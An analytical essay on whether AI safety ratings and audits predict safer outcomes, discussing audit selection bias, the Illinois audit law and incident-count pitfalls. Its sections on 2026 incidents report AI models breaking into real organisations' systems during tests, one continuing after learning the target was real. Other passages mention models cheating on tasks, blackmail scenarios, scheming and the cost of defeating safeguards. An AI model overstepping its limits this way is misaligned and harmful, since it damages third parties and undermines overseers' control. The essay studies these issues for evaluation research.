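A transparency rating avoids the dilemma because it is meant to measure disclosure. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves when some important companies didn't provide one. xAI tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for the lowest score, which makes it more plausible that low disclosure contributed to xAI's F in the safety index.

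Changes in participation also affect comparisons over time. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that companies initially had little or no interest in the survey, but more than half now take part. He sees this as a sign that they care, but a company that starts answering could improve its grade without improving its safety.

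### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral's business customers can decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and add the safety controls they need. An assessor who looks only at Mistral would miss those controls.

This complaint is fair for some of the indicators. One, for instance, rewards companies for preventing customers from removing safety measures through fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), which a company can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. But openness can't explain all of Mistral's result. Mistral got an F in the domains that cover its safety framework and its whistleblowing policy, which a company writes itself whether or not its models are open. It also got an F for current harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator and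 the safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also produce open models according to an AFP story carried by NDTV, both got a C- in that domain.

Mistral also didn't answer the survey, although Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted it "many, many times". Mistral may have seen little point in answering. Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, and the institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks. Companies that disagree with an assessor have less reason to cooperate, so a rating may partly reflect whether a company agrees with its assessor.

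Developers of open models face a different disadvantage when outsiders test models instead of reading documents. Outsiders need the developer's permission to run deeper tests on closed models but not on open ones, so they may find more faults in open models simply because they can test them more thoroughly.

### Choosing what to test and what to publish

Developers that cooperate usually have a say in what outsiders examine. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, while Redwood Research reviewed how OpenAI's training affected its models' chains of thought. An outside review at Google DeepMind covered the company's case that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Buck Shlegeris classes the METR review as hard to compare across companies, and the same problem applies to the other two. Because the reviews addressed different questions,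 they can't be used to rank the three developers, even if each was rigorous.

If developers put forward the models and risks on which they expect to do well, they will look safer than they are. Larger developers can gain more from this because they have more models to choose from. Suppose that a developer's models are all equally safe, but chance gives their test scores a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that picks the better of two scores will average 5.6 points above its true level, and one that picks the best of five will average 11.6 points above it.

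The bias can also make a developer look worse. A developer might ask outsiders to review the risk that worries it most, and its published reviews would then focus on its weakest points. The Future of Life Institute limits companies' choice by assessing risk tests of their current flagship models, but it still depends on tests that the companies ran or arranged.

Developers usually have more control than auditors over whether a report is published. Suppose that half of all audits find a serious fault, and that companies allow 90% of the clean reports to be published but only 30% of the reports that find one. A quarter of the published reports would then describe a serious fault. Outsiders who didn't know about the unpublished reports would think audited developers were much safer than they are.

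Assessors sometimes choose to make companies hard to compare. Shlegeris describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for this purpose. One reason to do this is that rankings, though they pressure companies to behave better, also make them warier of sharing information. Other reports base their public conclusions on private facts, which protects commercial secrets but prevents readers from checking what the assessor omitted. The assessments with the deepest access are therefore often the hardest to compare, while the easiest to compare, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, rely mostly on public information.

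### When the wrong companies volunteer

Certification can suffer from what economists call adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to take part. A dishonest company may want a certificate more than an honest one does, because it has more to gain from looking trustworthy. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, certified companies could be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

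*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year for certification. Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the web's most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's automated system signed up to each site with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

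Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. Edelman points out that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Here, trustworthy sites were less likely to have the seal (0.17%) than untrustworthy ones (0.38%).

The difference remained significant after Edelman controlled for the popularity of each site and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether the difference arose because TRUSTe's members had more complicated sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. When he looked only at sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, the association was weaker but still significant at the 5% level.

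TRUSTe replied to Edelman's findings before the 2009 paper appeared. It alleged several inaccuracies and said that SiteAdvisor had in some cases erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But SiteAdvisor ran the same test on sites without the seal, so a harsh test could explain the gap only if it was especially harsh on the kinds of site that TRUSTe certified. Edelman tried to rule this out by looking at complicated sites separately.

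Edelman attributes the result to lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Its pool of members also seems to have worsened as less reputable sites took advantage of the reputation early members had built. Of the sites certified in January 2000, 1.8% were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006. This comparison is rough because Edelman had only recent safety ratings and had to assume the sites hadn't changed.

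A rival seal called BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. That suggests stricter checks help, but the numbers are small and the difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. The stricter checks also slowed certification. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

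A demanding assessment can instead attract companies that are already careful, because they expect to pass and have less to fix. This favourable selection makes audits look more effective than they are, whereas adverse selection can make a useful audit look worthless or harmful. Either could arise wherever organisations volunteer for inspection, including workplaces and hospitals.

So far, the AI developers that get outside reviews seem to be mostly the ones that do better on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had in-depth reviews, and they hold the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. But they are also well funded, so it's hard to tell whether they volunteer because they are careful or because they can afford to. Companies also sometimes invite outsiders in because something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.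 If cheap certificates with little checking become common in AI, TRUSTe's experience suggests that careless developers will be among the first to want one.

### Audits required by law

Compulsory audits remove the problem of who volunteers, at least among developers that have to comply. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer needs an audit every year if it has trained a frontier model and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is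 later.

California and New York use the same thresholds as Illinois in their frontier AI laws but don't require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from companies reporting on their own compliance to outsiders verifying it.

The Act also limits developers' freedom over what auditors examine. Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, and auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risks. But one of those requirements is that the developer follow its own safety framework. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer set the thresholds, so two developers could both pass while holding themselves to very different standards.

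Developers also keep some influence over the auditor and the published result. They choose and pay the auditor, although neither side may have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. A developer can therefore no longer withhold a bad report entirely, but it can still affect how much outsiders learn from it. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack formal auditing experience.

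The thresholds make the effect of audits harder to study. Both measure resources, so the law ties auditing to resources more tightly than voluntary choice would. A company with little revenue can build a very capable model without needing an audit, unless it belongs to a group whose combined revenue exceeds $500 million.

Controlling for revenue would not do much to separate the effect of audits from the effect of size. A regression would need some large frontier developers without audits, or some small ones with them, to estimate what an audit does at a given size. Otherwise, the estimate depends on guessing how safety changes with size outside the range that includes both audited and unaudited developers. Researchers might compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but few frontier developers are likely to be that close to it. According to Crowell &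 Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois law as written covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world. If all those above the threshold comply, researchers will have no unaudited developers of similar size to compare them with.

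## What counts as a safer outcome, and how can it be measured?

Besides comparable developers, a study of audits or ratings needs a measure of how safe each developer turned out to be. The four main candidates are how models behave on safety benchmarks, how much effort it takes to defeat their safeguards, how many incidents become known, and how much harm people suffer. A good measure would track real harm, be comparable across developers, and not depend on the audit or rating being tested, but none of the four meets all three criteria.

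| Outcome | Link to real harm | Comparability across developers | Independence from the audit or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark behaviour | Loose | Good, if every model takes the same test | None, if the rating includes the same benchmarks |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Fairly close for deliberate misuse, weak for accidents | Good only if testers have the same skill, time and access | Poor, if the auditor also runs the outcome test |
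| Recorded incidents | Close, for the incidents that come to light | Poor | Poor, because audits change what developers detect and disclose |
| Harm to people | Direct | Poor, because causes are disputed and usage differs | Good, unless raters already use the same deaths or lawsuits as evidence |

### Benchmarks and safeguard tests

Benchmarks are the easiest outcome to compare, but they leave out a lot of harm. The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance a floor rather than a full picture. Because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, it expects to understate the scope of harm, which includes self-harm, wrongful deaths and effects on education.

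The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards is a closer measure of how well they protect the public from misuse. Someone who needs 100 hours of expert work to get harmful help from a model is more likely to give up than someone who needs one hour. But the number of hours depends on the testers' skill and access, so figures from different teams are hard to compare. Some tests end before the testers succeed. If a team beats one model in 30 hours and gives up on another after 40, all we know about the second is that it would have taken them more than 40 hours. Leaving the second model out of the average would ignore the stronger safeguards. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods for analyzing survival data would work here too.

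An auditor shouldn't also run the outcome test. If the developer fixes a weakness the auditor found and the auditor then repeats its original test, the score will improve even if the model is still vulnerable to everything the auditor didn't try. A different team using its own methods would give a fairer result.

Safeguard tests on released models also provide little evidence about accidents that happen while the safeguards are off. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests for which the companies had switched off their usual protections against misuse. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

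### Circularity

A rating will appear to predict an outcome if that outcome was used to calculate it. The current-harms domain of the Future of Life Institute's index includes safety benchmarks and major incidents, so testing the index against either is partly circular.

If the index's six domain scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the overall grade would still have a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with the current-harms score, because that score is one of the six in the average. If the nine indicators in that domain were also uncorrelated, with equal variance and equal weight, the grade would have a correlation of about 0.27 with the four benchmark indicators combined. A researcher who used zero as the baseline would mistake this built-in correlation for predictive power.

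Removing the current-harms domain before testing the index would make the test less circular, but it would also affect the ranking. xAI got an F in that domain, well below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so going by the published grades, those two would lose most or all of their overall lead over xAI. Some circularity might remain, because a reviewer who had seen a company's poor benchmark scores could have marked it down in other domains too.

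An outcome is a better test of the index if nobody knew about it when the reviewers gave their grades. No developer had disclosed the 2026 intrusions by the index's cut-off date, so they couldn't have affected the Summer 2026 grades. Reviewers for the next edition can take them into account, and the intrusions will then no longer be an independent test of the index.

### Why incident counts mislead

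An audit can change how many incidents occur, what share of them are detected, and what share of the detected incidents are disclosed. The number of incidents on record is the product of these three.

Raw incident counts are biased against good audits in particular, because a good audit should improve detection as well as safety. Suppose a developer has 10 incidents a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 2. An audit then improves both its safety and its monitoring. The developer now has 5 incidents a year and detects 80% of them, so it records 4. Recorded incidents have doubled even though actual incidents have halved. The recorded number would have fallen only if the developer had detected less than 40% of the 5 incidents.

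The opposite bias can make a bad audit look effective. If the audit only makes managers nervous about publicity, and they cut the share of incidents they disclose from 80% to 20%, recorded incidents will fall by three quarters. The developer will be as dangerous as before. Controlling for resources wouldn't correct either error, because the audit itself changed the reporting.

Incident counts also need a denominator, such as the number of users. If one developer has 800 million users and 8 recorded incidents, and another has 20 million users and 1 recorded incident, the smaller developer's rate is five times as high. If the press also reports half of the larger developer's incidents but only a tenth of the smaller one's, the true counts are 16 and 10, and the smaller developer's rate is 25 times as high.

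### The intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test that no outside evaluator was running. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI says its own security team also found the activity. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

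OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents dating back to April. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for security risks, and neither company knew the environment had internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so these incidents might never have been counted if Anthropic hadn't looked.

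Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, which its automated search had initially missed. The incident dated from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

Meta's and Google's incidents also happened in tests by Irregular, which says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting the case first.

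Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). An incident count at the end of August would therefore have shown zero for Google. Google argued that the incident didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped when it recognised its mistake.

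In a naive count of the organisations that each developer's models broke into, Anthropic has 4, Google 3, OpenAI 1 and Meta 1. OpenAI's figure excludes a few accounts that its models accessed on other services. These four developers hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the five companies below them don't appear in these disclosures. Across the nine companies, the correlation between index score and number of break-ins is 0.87, which taken literally means that models from companies with better safety grades tend to hack more organisations.

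More plausibly, the top four companies do more of the testing in which such incidents happen and are discovered. A developer that never tests its models' hacking ability can't have an accident during such a test, and the index gives companies credit for using outside testers. Anthropic also searched its old records for incidents. The other companies may have had none or may not have looked.

Better reporting doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Irregular accidentally left internet access open, and models then broke into real companies. Outside testing led to that harm, so a fair estimate of its effect on safety would have to include the break-ins.

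### One fault or several incidents?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that disclosures after Anthropic's July report concern the same underlying issue. In that scenario, a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain, and models from several developers attacked that domain. A count by developer could therefore include the same victim several times.

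Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count, and Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with a single scenario because each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Those incidents could be counted as one misconfiguration, three victims or six test runs. OpenAI's total is also uncertain. The Record lists OpenAI among the developers whose models reached the internet during Irregular's tests, which suggests at least one case separate from the Hugging Face attack. It also reports that Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total.

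The rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. The first rate is more useful for judging how risky the tests were because it covers only runs in which the model could have reached the internet.

Irregular ran the same scenario on several developers' models, so it may be able to compare them more fairly than anyone else. It could publish the number of runs for each developer and the number in which the model attacked the real company. But Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000, a study would need about 245,000 runs per developer (for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level).

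Researchers could get more data from each run by recording what a model does once it has evidence that its target is real. After getting such evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer Anthropic research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. A controlled version would be a benchmark, and benchmark results are less closely linked to real harm.

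### Incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entries have AI-generated summaries and are labelled as either incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it could have.

The monitor has two entries dated 6 August for what appears to be the same Meta intrusion. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes harm to property and disruption of operations, but OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers break-ins at three organisations in one entry. Counting these entries would give Meta two incidents and Anthropic one.

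The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, groups press articles and other reports about the same event under one incident, which reduces double counting. It also names the alleged developer, the organisation that deployed the system and those harmed. However, both databases depend on what becomes public, and neither records how much people use each developer's models. They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate incident rates by developer.

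METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more specialised collection, has the same weakness. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta, although both took part in the assessment for which METR first compiled the list. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

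### Harm to people

Measuring harm directly avoids the question of whether a test or an incident matters, but someone still has to establish what caused the harm. For example, the Future of Life Institute's record of major incidents cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed 175 to 180 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Depending on whether a researcher attributes those deaths to Anthropic, the company has either by far the highest death toll of the nine companies or no deaths attributed to it in this record.

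Responsibility for harm can be unclear even when everyone agrees which product was involved. Families sued Google over the deaths of teenagers who had used Character.AI chatbots, arguing in one case that Google co-created the product. Google replied that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled, so no court decided how much of the harm should be counted as Google's.

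Incidents also differ greatly in how much harm they cause. The institute's record has one entry for xAI, whose Grok model produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children, according to researchers. It also has one for Mistral, after hackers stole the company's source code. A count of incidents would treat the two companies as equal. The estimate of Grok's images is a better outcome measure because it gives the scale of the harm and comes from outside researchers rather than xAI, though few harms leave evidence that can be counted this way.

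### Catastrophes too rare to count

The outcomes that most worry many safety researchers, such as an AI system escaping human control, can't be measured by counting past cases because there are none. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the event is rare. If nine companies each went five years without a catastrophe, the annual chance of one at each company could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or more than 330 years for the nine companies.

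Showing that a rating predicts catastrophes would be even harder. Suppose well-rated developers had a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe each year, and badly rated ones had a 1 in 100 chance. A study would need about 10,000 company-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and around 70 catastrophes would happen in that time. The models would also change so much that data from the early years would barely apply to the later ones.

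Researchers can study near misses instead. METR grades incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which at least separates trivial cases from serious ones. METR uses Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its grade, even though 7 of the incidents come from that model's system card.

Near misses are evidence about catastrophes only if the two have similar causes. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the intrusions in Irregular's tests without making any model less willing to attack a real company. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but may not as models become more capable.

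## How much of measured safety do capability, compute and size explain?

Benchmarks and safeguard tests are the only outcomes that cover enough models for researchers to compare safety with capability. The more capability explains the differences in safety between models, the less a rating can add.

### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 27 base models, which only continue a text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The title refers to passing off an improvement in capability as progress on safety. The capability scores came from 12 benchmarks on subjects ranging from common sense to mathematics and medicine.

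They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 benchmark scores into one capability score. They rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, then took the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This capability score captured 70.8% of the variance across the 12 benchmarks for chat models and 78.3% for base models, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

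For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between capability and safety, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. The table shows some of their results for chat models, and higher scores always mean safer. The last column is the square of the correlation with capability.

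| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute | Rank variance that capability explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.888 | 0.916 | 79% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.816 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 | 66% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.787 | 0.798 | 62% |
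| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.777 | 0.772 | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes in blind comparisons | 0.621 | 0.615 | 39% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 | 0.342 | 11% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 | 8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when a question is unclear | −0.373 | −0.175 | 14% |
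| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.499 | −0.316 | 25% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 | 45% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, MT-Bench measures capability as much as most capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 0.4 as low. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results for the three bias benchmarks (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ) are compatible with no relationship.

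Ren and colleagues were mainly worried about high positive correlations between capability and safety scores, because those let a company advertise a bigger model as a safer one. A test of ratings must also account for strong negative correlations. Capability explains more of the variation in sycophancy scores than in Chatbot Arena scores, but more capable models do worse on sycophancy. If better-rated developers also build more capable models, a study that ignored capability would overstate how well their ratings predict truthfulness and understate how well they predict sycophancy.

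The correlation between BBQ scores and capability changed sign depending on which type of question was measured. It was −0.373 for ambiguous questions, where the right response is to admit that the text doesn't settle the matter, and 0.768 for disambiguated questions, where the text contains the answer. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have nevertheless presented the disambiguated scores as a measure of safety.

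The compute column mostly follows the capability column, so we can't tell from this study whether compute explains anything beyond what capability does. The study also covers a much wider range of capability than a comparison of frontier developers would. One of the weakest chat models had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while one of the strongest had 70 billion. If the spread in capability were half as wide, the usual correction for range restriction would reduce MT-Bench's correlation from 0.79 to about 0.54.

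There is also some doubt about whether all of these benchmarks measure safety. Ren and colleagues included GPQA because researchers use it in experiments on supervising very capable AI, and Chatbot Arena because it measures whether people like a model's answers. Researchers have since used both to measure capability, including in studies described below. If we leave out such benchmarks and those that test knowledge, only the weak or negative results in the table remain.

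### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have fully repeated the study on newer models. The closest is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), in which Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

In R-Judge, one of the four, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe or harmless. The correlation with MMLU is 0.71 if the score weights both kinds of record equally, but 0.16 if it counts only the harmless records that the model identifies correctly. As with BBQ, whether the benchmark looks like a capability test depends on the metric.

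Capability matters less on the two widely run benchmarks that test models as agents. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model carries out, and InjecAgent tests whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes. Across the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues list scores, the rank correlation with GPQA is about 0.12 for AgentHarm safety and 0.29 for InjecAgent robustness, and neither is significant. In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leaks, more capable models behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models).

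Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small samples are. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, but fell to 0.16 when they tested more. The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies, so a correlation between its grades and capability could be just as misleading.

Two other benchmarks also suggest a weak link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents resort to dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's standing on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher MMLU scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After removing each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model that is relatively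 weak in German, for example, isn't noticeably easier to attack in German. This adjustment also removes any link between overall capability and safety across models, so the result doesn't rule one out.

Safety may not be a single quantity, so it may be a mistake to ask how much of it capability explains. Capability does behave roughly like a single quantity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks for 156 models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis for the 134 of 192 models that had complete scores on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance. They needed three factors to reach 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends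 on context.

Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). If truthfulness still tracked capability as closely as it did in 2024, the correlation between strictness and capability could be at most about 0.59, and might be zero. This limit is only a rough guide because it combines results from different sets of models. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value between the two kinds of benchmark. A developer can therefore raise its model's score on one safety benchmark and lower it on another without making the model more capable.

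The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines both kinds of refusal, so its relationship with capability could differ from that of refusal rates alone. The launch article has separate charts of the index and of refusal rates against intelligence, and the index covers 56 models, twice the number of chat models in *Safetywashing*. But an upward slope in either chart would be hard to interpret, because closed models are more capable on average than open-weight ones and are also the only ones that Artificial Analysis tests with their surrounding protections.

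Such protections can completely determine a score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because moderation software blocked the prompts before they reached the models. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.48, while a DeepSeek model that doesn't scored 0.52.

### Safeguards depend on effort

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared models' capability, measured by GPQA score, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The attacks came from participants in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Capability explained 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

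AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. This is consistent with its finding that one system took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as another from six months earlier. However, AISI gives no measure of companies' effort or resources, so its conclusion is an informed judgement based on testing more than 30 systems and working with their developers.

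The resources AISI has in mind are what a company actually spends on safeguards, whereas a list of developers by revenue shows only what they could spend. Wealth might explain most of what a rating seems to predict if rich developers almost always spend more on safeguards, but a rating could still add something by identifying any that spend little.

Some evidence points to the second possibility. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a reliable way past the safeguards cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. All four developers could afford strong safeguards, and Google's parent company is one of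 the richest in the world. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that neither wealth nor capability guarantees strong safeguards.

AISI adds that companies choose which of their systems get their most advanced protections, so even an exact figure for a company's safety spending would not explain all the safety differences between its models.

A study of safeguards may still need to control for capability despite AISI's result, because a weak overall correlation can result from two strong effects that cancel out. AISI notes that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences haven't kept up, for instance because it can process a language that the software monitoring it can't. But developers of capable models also tend to have more money for defences.

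Suppose capability and resources have a correlation of 0.7, and every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a one-unit increase in resources raises robustness by 0.6 when capability is held fixed, and a one-unit increase in capability lowers it by 0.4 when resources are held fixed. The overall correlation between capability and robustness would be −0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.02. A researcher who dropped capability because this correlation is near zero would estimate the effect of resources as 0.32 instead of 0.6. Capability is probably a weak confounder for this outcome, but a study should still include it to avoid this kind of error.

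### How much depends on who built the model?

Failure-First Research, a group that tests the safety of AI agents and robots, focused on the company rather than on capability or resources. In an unreviewed blog post covering 21 models from 12 providers, it reports that the provider's identity explained 65.3% of the variance in how often attacks succeeded, while the number of parameters explained 1.1%. It concludes that identity is 57.5 times more predictive than size.

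Most of the 65.3% could be an artefact of so many providers sharing so few models. The analysis predicts each model's result from its provider's average. When a provider has only one model, that average is the model's own result, so the prediction is perfect whatever the provider did. OpenAI and Nvidia each had at least three models, so at least five of the 12 providers had only one.

If we shuffled the 21 models at random among the 12 providers, identity would still explain 11/20, or 55%, of the variance on average. (The 11 is the number of providers minus one, and the 20 is the number of models minus one.) The standard adjustment for this gives:

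1 − (1 − 0.653) × 20/9 ≈ 0.23

The 9 is the number of models minus the number of providers. After the adjustment, provider identity explains about 23% of the variance instead of 65%. A random grouping would explain at least as much about 26% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. The same adjustment reduces the share explained by parameter count to zero, so the ratio between the two shares isn't meaningful.

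These calculations treat each model as one observation, because hundreds of attacks on one model provide evidence about only that model. Counting every attack separately would greatly increase the number of observations and lower the share expected by chance, but it would exaggerate how much evidence there is about providers.

Failure-First Research warns that it tested providers on partly different sets of prompts and that some samples are small. It also has a commercial interest, since *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* advertises its red-team assessments (tests in which experts attack a system) and the blog post advises buyers to test models against attack.

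Its figures also show large differences within companies. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's smallest model 51.7% of the time and against its largest 15.3%, a wider gap than between the averages for Anthropic (9.0%) and Nvidia (38.8%). Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with 0% for a small model and 29.5% for a large one, but the group suspects that the small model didn't understand the attacks.

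A company's record can also depend on the kind of test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, in Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of tasks, the highest rate in the comparison. But malicious instructions hidden in prompts succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, one of the lowest rates. These are different models, so some of the contrast may come from the models rather than the tests.

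Even a reliable estimate of how much variance provider identity explains wouldn't show why providers differ, because identity includes a company's money, its staff, how much its leaders care about safety, and whether anyone audits it. The estimate would still put an upper limit on how much company-level factors could explain. A company rating gives every model from that company the same grade, so it can't explain differences between those models. If provider identity really explained 23% of the variance, then wealth, culture, audits and ratings, measured only at company level, could together explain at most 23%. This limit doesn't apply to ratings of individual models.

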